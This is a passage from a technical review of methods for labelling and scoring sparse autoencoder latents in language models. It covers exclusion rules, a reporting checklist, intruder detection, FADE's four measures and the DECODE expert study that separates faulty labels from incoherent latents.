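| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents, the Pile | 15% | 30% | 26% to 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents, RedPajama-v2 | 10% | 30% | 27% to 37% |

Even if both SAEs have the same pass rate, the larger can look better or worse than the smaller, depending on how its rare latents are counted. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more dataset-specific latents, which would explain why so many of them hardly fire on RedPajama. The problem grows with SAE size. If 70 percent of the live latents in the 34-million-latent SAE from *Scaling Monosemanticity* had passing labels, counting the dead latents as unlabeled would raise the unlabeled share from 30 to about 76 percent.

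Whether the denominator should include latents that never fire in the corpus depends on the question. These latents play no part in how the SAE describes that corpus, so it makes sense to leave them out when studying the model's behavior on that text. A count of how many of an SAE's latents have labels should include them, but "unlabeled" then covers both latents that nobody could test and latents whose labels failed.

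Rare latents might pass more or less often than the others. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability fell as firing rate rose, which suggests that rare latents could be easier to label. But an explainer has fewer exemplars of a rare latent, and fewer exemplars led to slightly worse labels in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. The scored latents therefore can't be treated as representative of the rest without further evidence.

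A minimum number of exemplars can exclude even more latents. Van der Ben and colleagues used 320,000 tokens from each corpus, in 10,000 sequences of 32. For Apertus-8B, they drew 2,000 latents to get about 250 that were active. In the experiment on corpora, 264 latents had at least one exemplar in some corpus, but only 130 had ten, so requiring exactly ten would have removed 51 percent. For Pythia-160M, the same rule would have cut the sample by 45 percent, from 258 to 143.

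A minimum of ten exemplars and a minimum of 200 firings exclude latents at similar firing rates because the second is applied to a much larger corpus. Ten firings in 320,000 tokens is one in 32,000, and 200 firings in 10 million is one in 50,000. Apart from differences in how the studies define an activation, the ten-exemplar rule is therefore somewhat stricter, even though its minimum count is lower.

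When the ten-exemplar rule is applied to the whole Apertus sample, the unlabeled share depends heavily on the denominator. If 70 percent of the 130 scored latents passed, 91 would be labeled. The unlabeled share would then be 30 percent of the latents scored, but 95 percent of the 2,000 latents drawn.

The choice of corpora can exclude latents too. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on at least one of the four corpora, 215 fired on Wikipedia and only 190 fired on all four. A study that compares labels across all four corpora can use only those 190, so it leaves out latents that respond only to particular kinds of text.

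Experimenters can also select latents deliberately. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts simulation scoring to SAEs on vision models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, an explainer writes a label from the captions and activations of five images, and a scorer predicts the activations on another five strongly activating images and five random ones. The reported average covers only a subset of latents that the researchers classed as relevant. It is useful for comparing SAEs under that selection rule, but it can't be converted into a share of all latents.

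### What a comparable figure has to state

The literature survey by van der Ben and colleagues lists factors that earlier studies found to affect label scores. Scores tend to be lower for larger SAEs and later layers, and higher for latents than for neurons. They also depend on parts of the pipeline, such as the exemplars, the explainer, the scorer and the prompt. Someone comparing two SAEs wants to measure the effects of the SAE and the model, but published scores also include the effects of the pipeline.

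The choice of corpus mattered little in Paulo and colleagues' experiments but much more in the newer ones. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the corpus matters more in evaluation than in training, but Paulo and colleagues also changed the corpus they used for labeling and scoring. A simpler explanation is that Paulo and colleagues compared medians, which hide changes in individual latents. Average detection scores in the newer study were also fairly stable, at 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora on Pythia.

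To make studies easier to compare, van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist with five items, one for each of the sources of variation they consider most important plus a measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer, which they kept fixed in every experiment. It also leaves out the pass mark and the exclusions, although their own counts show how much exclusions can matter. Those omissions are less serious for average scores, which need no pass mark, than for unlabeled shares. A list for unlabeled shares would need all of these:

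| Item | In the checklist? | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Yes | Name, size and type of text |
| Exemplars | Yes | Number and method of selection |
| Draws | Yes | Number of independent draws |
| Explainer | Yes | Name and version |
| Stability | Yes | Intraclass correlation or overlap of the top latents |
| Scorer | No | Name and version |
| Test | No | Type of score, number of firing and non-firing excerpts, and source of the non-firing ones |
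| Pass mark | No | Value, score from guessing, and rule for latents with several labels |
| Exclusions | No | Minimum number of firings, and how many latents the study drew, dropped and scored |

Suppose a study draws 1,000 latents at random from the large Gemma SAE and drops 300 that fire no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2. Llama 3.1 70B labels the other 700 from 40 exemplars each and scores the labels on 100 firing and 100 random non-firing excerpts. With a pass mark of 0.63 on detection, 210 labels fail. The study can report an unlabeled share of 30 percent among scored latents and 21 to 51 percent among all latents, depending on how many of the 300 dropped latents count as unlabeled. It can also report the number of draws and a measure of stability.

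If the study also publishes the 700 individual scores, readers can apply a different pass mark without running the pipeline again. But they can't calculate the share that another scorer or a set of near misses would have produced. That would require scoring a sample of the same latents under both protocols.

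## Studies that separate faulty labels from incoherent latents

A low label score can result from a faulty label or an incoherent latent, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Some researchers have therefore tested latents without labels, while others have looked for combinations of scores that indicate which is at fault. In the most detailed attempt, experts sorted the failures by hand.

### Finding the intruder

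In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose tested latents without using labels. Their version of intruder detection gives a judge five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four come from the same decile of the latent's activations, and the fifth (the intruder) activates other latents but not this one. For a latent that fires on units of measurement, the four might be "2000 kg of steel were", "10 tons of wheat in", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since", with "The dog was walking in" as the intruder.

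Paulo and Belrose use a broader definition of an interpretable latent in this test. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell excerpts where it fires from excerpts where it doesn't, even if that person can't put the difference into words. A latent for a concept that has no name could therefore pass.

The two researchers were the human judges for 105 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the firing excerpts came from the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the latents and below 30 percent for one in seven.

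*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* doesn't give the share of latents at the 20 percent chance level, but it can't be more than one in seven. That limit is uncertain. The paper's 2025 preprint gives the same fractions for only 56 latents, so they may not have been updated for the larger sample. People also had only 10 to 20 trials per latent. If a person can find a latent's intruders 40 percent of the time, the latent would still score below 30 percent in about one of every five sets of 15 trials.

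Language models ranked the latents nearly as well as people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, compared with 0.87 between the scores of two people who judged the same 40 latents. People mostly scored the latents higher than Claude did, so an estimate of the share of incoherent latents based on Claude's scores would probably be too high.

A weak judge makes this problem much worse. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 percent of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores. An experimenter who relied on it would conclude that most latents are incoherent. Intruder detection removes the explainer as a source of error, but its results still depend on the judge.

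The marks may also help the judge pick out the intruder, because the experimenters mark the tokens that activate the latent in the other examples but mark a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Random marks revealed many answers in the fuzzing items that Chen examined, and Paulo and Belrose report no label-blind baseline for their own items.

### Strong and weak activations

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent responds to the same thing at every activation strength. In this version, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile than the other four. If a latent only marks whether one concept is present, its weak and strong excerpts should look alike, and the judge should do no better than guessing.

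Llama 3.1 70B found the odd excerpt 51 percent of the time when four excerpts came from the top decile and one from the bottom. It was right only about 13 percent of the time when one strong excerpt was placed among four weak ones. The strongest excerpts seem to share something that the weak ones lack, while the weak ones seem to have less in common.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't both have a single meaning and be simply on or off. An explainer can write a label that covers a latent's weak activations only if those activations also follow a pattern. They often seem to, since people still found intruders among weakly activating excerpts much more often than chance.

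### Comparing excerpts by their embeddings

Intruder detection needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also developed a test that uses a small embedding model. Example-embedding scoring turns excerpts into vectors and checks whether those that activate the latent lie close together. For each new excerpt q, it computes a margin:

Δ(q) = average cosine similarity to q's own group − average cosine similarity to the other group

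The two groups are excerpts on which the latent fires and excerpts on which it doesn't. Suppose a new firing excerpt has an average similarity of 0.6 to the other firing excerpts and 0.4 to the non-firing ones. Its margin is 0.2, so it is closer to its own group. The experimenters repeat this with many excerpts of both kinds and summarize the results as an AUROC.

An off-the-shelf embedding model's scores correlated with human intruder detection at only 0.42, probably because the model didn't process the marks around the firing tokens correctly. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.78.

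The fine-tuning makes the test less independent of labels. Paulo and Belrose trained the model on about 300 latents from another network, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so it learned to judge similarity from latents that the standard pipeline could already label. Its scores correlate more strongly with fuzzing (0.87) than with the human judgments. The model could underrate latents whose patterns people recognize but explainers can't describe, which are the kind a test without labels should find.

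### Agreement with label scores

If bad labels caused most low scores, label-based scores should have little relation to how well a judge can find intruders. In fact, fuzzing scores follow intruder detection closely. The table gives Pearson correlations:

| | SmolLM2, human judge | SmolLM2, model judge | Gemma 2 9B, model judge | Pythia-160M, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
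| Detection | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Example embedding | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The figures cover 105 latents for SmolLM2, 50 for Gemma and 230 for Pythia, whose latents come from a skip transcoder. In all four columns, latents that are hard to recognize without a label also tend to get low fuzzing scores. Part of this agreement may come from the format, since fuzzing and intruder detection both mark tokens, while detection scoring does not.

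Many labels could still be faulty despite these correlations. If the scores are normally distributed, about 35 percent of the latents in the bottom quarter on fuzzing are outside the bottom quarter on human intruder detection. Among latents in the bottom quarter on detection scoring, the figure is about 53 percent. These latents do worse with a label than without one, which suggests a problem with the explainer or the scorer.

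Some of these mismatches must be due to chance, because a human score from 15 trials has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Intruder detection can also be too easy. The latent for "return" in financial text would probably pass with the label "the word return" or with no label at all, because intruders drawn from other latents' excerpts rarely contain the word. If its label then fails on near misses, the harder test items are as likely to be the cause as the explainer.

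Conversely, a latent with several triggers can fail intruder detection even though it can be labeled. If two of the four firing excerpts are about clothing and two contain the name Ernest, a judge may see no common pattern, but a label listing both triggers would predict well when the latent fires.

### Four measures of one label

*FADE*, by Puri, Jain and colleagues, keeps the label but measures its fit in four ways. An evaluating model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes texts from the label and rates ordinary text for the labeled concept. The measures are:

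- **Clarity:** whether texts written from the label activate the latent more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** whether ordinary text that contains the concept activates the latent more than text that doesn't.
- **Purity:** whether the latent's strong activations are limited to text that contains the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the latent's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

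Clarity and responsiveness both rescale the AUROC so that chance is 0:

score = |2 × AUROC − 1|

Purity is the average precision, which drops when text without the concept ranks among the strongest activations. Faithfulness compares the share of outputs that contain the concept when the latent is set to zero (R₀) with the highest share at any tested setting (R_max):

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

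If the concept appears in 10 percent of outputs when the latent is set to zero and in 28 percent at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.20.

Puri and colleagues use combinations of these scores to diagnose a bad match between a label and a unit. They give four examples:

| What the unit or label does | Low scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on "under someone's belt", and the label is about belts | Clarity | The label is close but not precise enough |
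| The unit fires on "each" and on many unrelated common words | Clarity and purity | The unit is mixed |
| The label names the unit's main concept, but the unit also fires on others | Purity | The unit has several meanings |
| The label is much broader than the unit's concept | Responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad |

The belt example is the most convincing. A model that writes about belts will mostly describe clothing, which doesn't activate the unit. But in ordinary text, the strongest activations involve the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity remain high. The unit has a clear pattern that a more precise label would capture.

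Low purity is harder to interpret. Suppose a latent fires equally often and equally strongly on clothing and the name Ernest. If its strongest excerpts are evenly split between the two, the label "clothing" gives it a purity of about 0.5. A label naming both would raise purity to nearly 1 without any change to the latent. Puri and colleagues accept such a label in principle, since they allow a unit to encode unrelated topics if its description covers them all. By that standard, a unit with several meanings can also have an incomplete label.

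### What better labels changed

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 random units at a time from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels from their own prompts:

| Units | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
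| SAE with 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

New labels for the smaller SAE raised clarity by 0.14 and purity by 0.09. The latents hadn't changed, so at least that much of the shortfall came from the old labels. Purity also varied with the explainer, averaging 0.35 on the smaller SAE with labels from Llama 3.2 1B, 0.66 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 1B is an extreme case because it often failed to answer in the required format, but purity clearly depends on more than the latent.

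The SAE latents had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of latents with low clarity and moderate to high responsiveness and purity, the same pattern as in the belt example. They conclude that latents are less mixed than neurons but harder to describe precisely. The larger SAE fits this explanation too, since its clarity was 0.11 to 0.14 lower than the smaller one's but its purity only 0.03 to 0.04 lower.

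These results are averages, and none of the four measures has a pass mark, so the results don't show how many latents have bad labels. The evaluating model also makes errors. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 percent of those it rated as clearly containing it.

### Latents that miss similar text

A latent can also have low clarity because it doesn't fire reliably on the concept it seems to represent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested this without labels by having a language model write new text that resembled a latent's exemplars, then checking whether the latent fired on it. Some latents with clear, consistent exemplars often failed to fire on the new text.

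Most of the tests described so far would give misleading results for such a latent. It could pass intruder detection because its firing excerpts have an obvious pattern. An explainer would describe that pattern correctly, but text written from the label would often fail to activate the latent. FADE would give it the same scores as the belt example, so the explainer would appear to be at fault. The actual cause may be that the latent covers only an arbitrary part of the concept, like the one that fires on "sta" words but not on "state".

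*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it is hard to tell whether the label or the latent is at fault. One SAE latent of Gemma 2 9B distinguishes English text that contains "living room" from other text with an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC falls to 0.64 on translated text, and the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its label mentions living rooms and parlors but not English. The explainer may have left out a condition, or the SAE may have failed to learn the general concept. In either case, adding "in English" would make the label accurate.

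### Wrong labels exposed by known categories

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets in which every text already had an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether it concerned Italy. They mainly tested whether SAE latents help to predict these answers. For each dataset, they also found the single latent that best separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts and had GPT-4o label it from its exemplars. A latent that separates the texts well should have a label related to the question.

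Three of the latents they list had labels that missed what the dataset had revealed:

| Category | AUROC | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| United Kingdom | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organizations |
| Clickbait | 0.967 | Events, activities or items in particular places |

The Italy label may be partly correct. If the exemplars came from scientific papers with Italian authors, an explainer could have described the Italian names but omitted that they came from papers. However, the dataset includes text about Italy that has nothing to do with research, which is evidence that the exemplars don't come from such papers.

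However, a high AUROC doesn't always show what a latent represents. Another latent separated news categories with an AUROC of about 0.99, although its label was about mathematical and programming notation. Kantamneni and colleagues think it was responding to text length, which happened to differ between the categories. The mismatch between the label and the news categories is not evidence that the label is wrong.

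The three faulty labels prove that an explainer can miss a coherent pattern, but they were selected as examples, and the study gives no error rate.

### Experts sort the failures

The DECODE study by Kim and colleagues provides the most direct estimate of how often labels are faulty and how often latents are incoherent. Three experts sorted 16,384 latents of Gemma 2 9B into five classes. For each latent, they had 20 exemplars from across its activation range, along with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the labels' fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

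The experts worked in three stages:

1. They compared latents with similar decoder directions and removed pairs that divided a concept arbitrarily.
2. They decided whether the labels for each remaining latent matched its exemplars.
3. For each latent with inadequate labels, they decided whether the explainers had missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or had no coherent pattern to find.

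At each stage, the expert judged a few dozen cases by hand. A classifier sorted the rest using summary statistics about each latent's activations and scores, plus a measure of how much the three explainers agreed. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments.

After the classifier had extended their judgments, 45 to 51 percent of the latents counted as well explained. The explainer's part of the failures, leaving out split pairs, is

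explainer's part = missed patterns / (missed patterns + incoherent latents)

The first four columns give the results for the full SAE, and the last two give the explainer's part after and before the classifier extended the judgments:

| Expert | Well explained | Incoherent | Missed pattern | Split pairs | Explainer's part, full SAE | Explainer's part, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
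| P1 | 51.3% | 43.5% | 4.9% | 0.3% | 10% | 24% (5 of 21) |
| P2 | 46.2% | 45.0% | 8.7% | 0.1% | 16% | 31% (9 of 29) |
| P3 | 44.7% | 46.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 16% | 19% (6 of 31) |

By these figures, most failures come from incoherent latents. Explainer errors account for 10 to 16 percent of failures in the full SAE and 19 to 31 percent of those the experts judged by hand. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend retraining the SAE rather than rewriting the explainer's prompt.

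### Problems with the estimates

The full-SAE estimates depend on very few examples of missed patterns. Expert P1 identified three latents with a missed pattern in the wording, which the classifier extended to 70. Expert P3 identified four, which the classifier extended to 820. One additional example can't account for a twelvefold difference, so the classifier probably drew very different boundaries for the two experts.

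The reference set consists of the 233 latents that at least one expert placed in a final class by hand. Kim and colleagues compared each expert's classes with this set using macro-F1, which averages F1 across the five classes and so gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's classes scored 0.23 to 0.29.

The latents in the reference set are harder than those in the SAE as a whole because the system steered the experts toward ambiguous ones. The classifier may have done better on ordinary latents, but there is no random sample to confirm this. The reference set also reflects one researcher's judgment, based on the same evidence the experts had.

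The hand-judged figures don't rely on the classifier's judgments, but they have the same selection problem. The system first recommended typical cases, then cases near the classifier's boundary, and finally cases on which several classifiers disagreed. Missed patterns could be more or less common among these latents than in the full SAE. The samples are also small. Even if P1's 21 latents had been a random sample, five of 21 would be compatible with a true share of 8 to 47 percent.

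The experts may also have been too strict. They rated only 55 to 75 percent of the reference set's well-explained latents as well explained, and they disagreed mainly about whether a latent was well explained or incoherent. For one latent, P2 read the explainers' suggestion "missing", found few exemplars that matched and rejected the labels. On a closer look, P2 found the idea in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the latent was well explained. Kim and colleagues treat this as a possible case of bias, since P2 had read the suggestion before the exemplars. But an expert who stopped after the first look might have called the latent incoherent.

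The incoherent class may also include latents with several unrelated triggers and latents that are easier to describe by their output. If a suitable label could describe a fifth of the latents classed as incoherent, the estimated share of failures due to patterns the explainer missed would rise from 10–16 percent to 28–33 percent for the full SAE. That share would reach half if 40 to 44 percent of the incoherent class were misclassified.

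Label scores can't correct these judgments. The score-only rule classified 58 percent of the incoherent latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10 percent as incoherent. The experts identified 67 to 87 percent against the same reference set. Their higher identification rate makes it more credible that the incoherent class is large, though its exact size is still uncertain.

Intruder detection suggests a much smaller class of incoherent latents than DECODE does, since only one in seven SmolLM2 latents scored below 30 percent. The two studies used different models and SAEs, but they also applied different standards. An intruder judge needs to find a resemblance among four excerpts of similar activation strength, while a DECODE label had to fit all 20 exemplars, including weak ones. A latent with a clear pattern in its strong activations but not in its weak ones could therefore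 pass intruder detection and fail in DECODE. Neither study ran the other's test. Running intruder detection on the latents that DECODE's experts called incoherent would show how many have a pattern that people can recognize.
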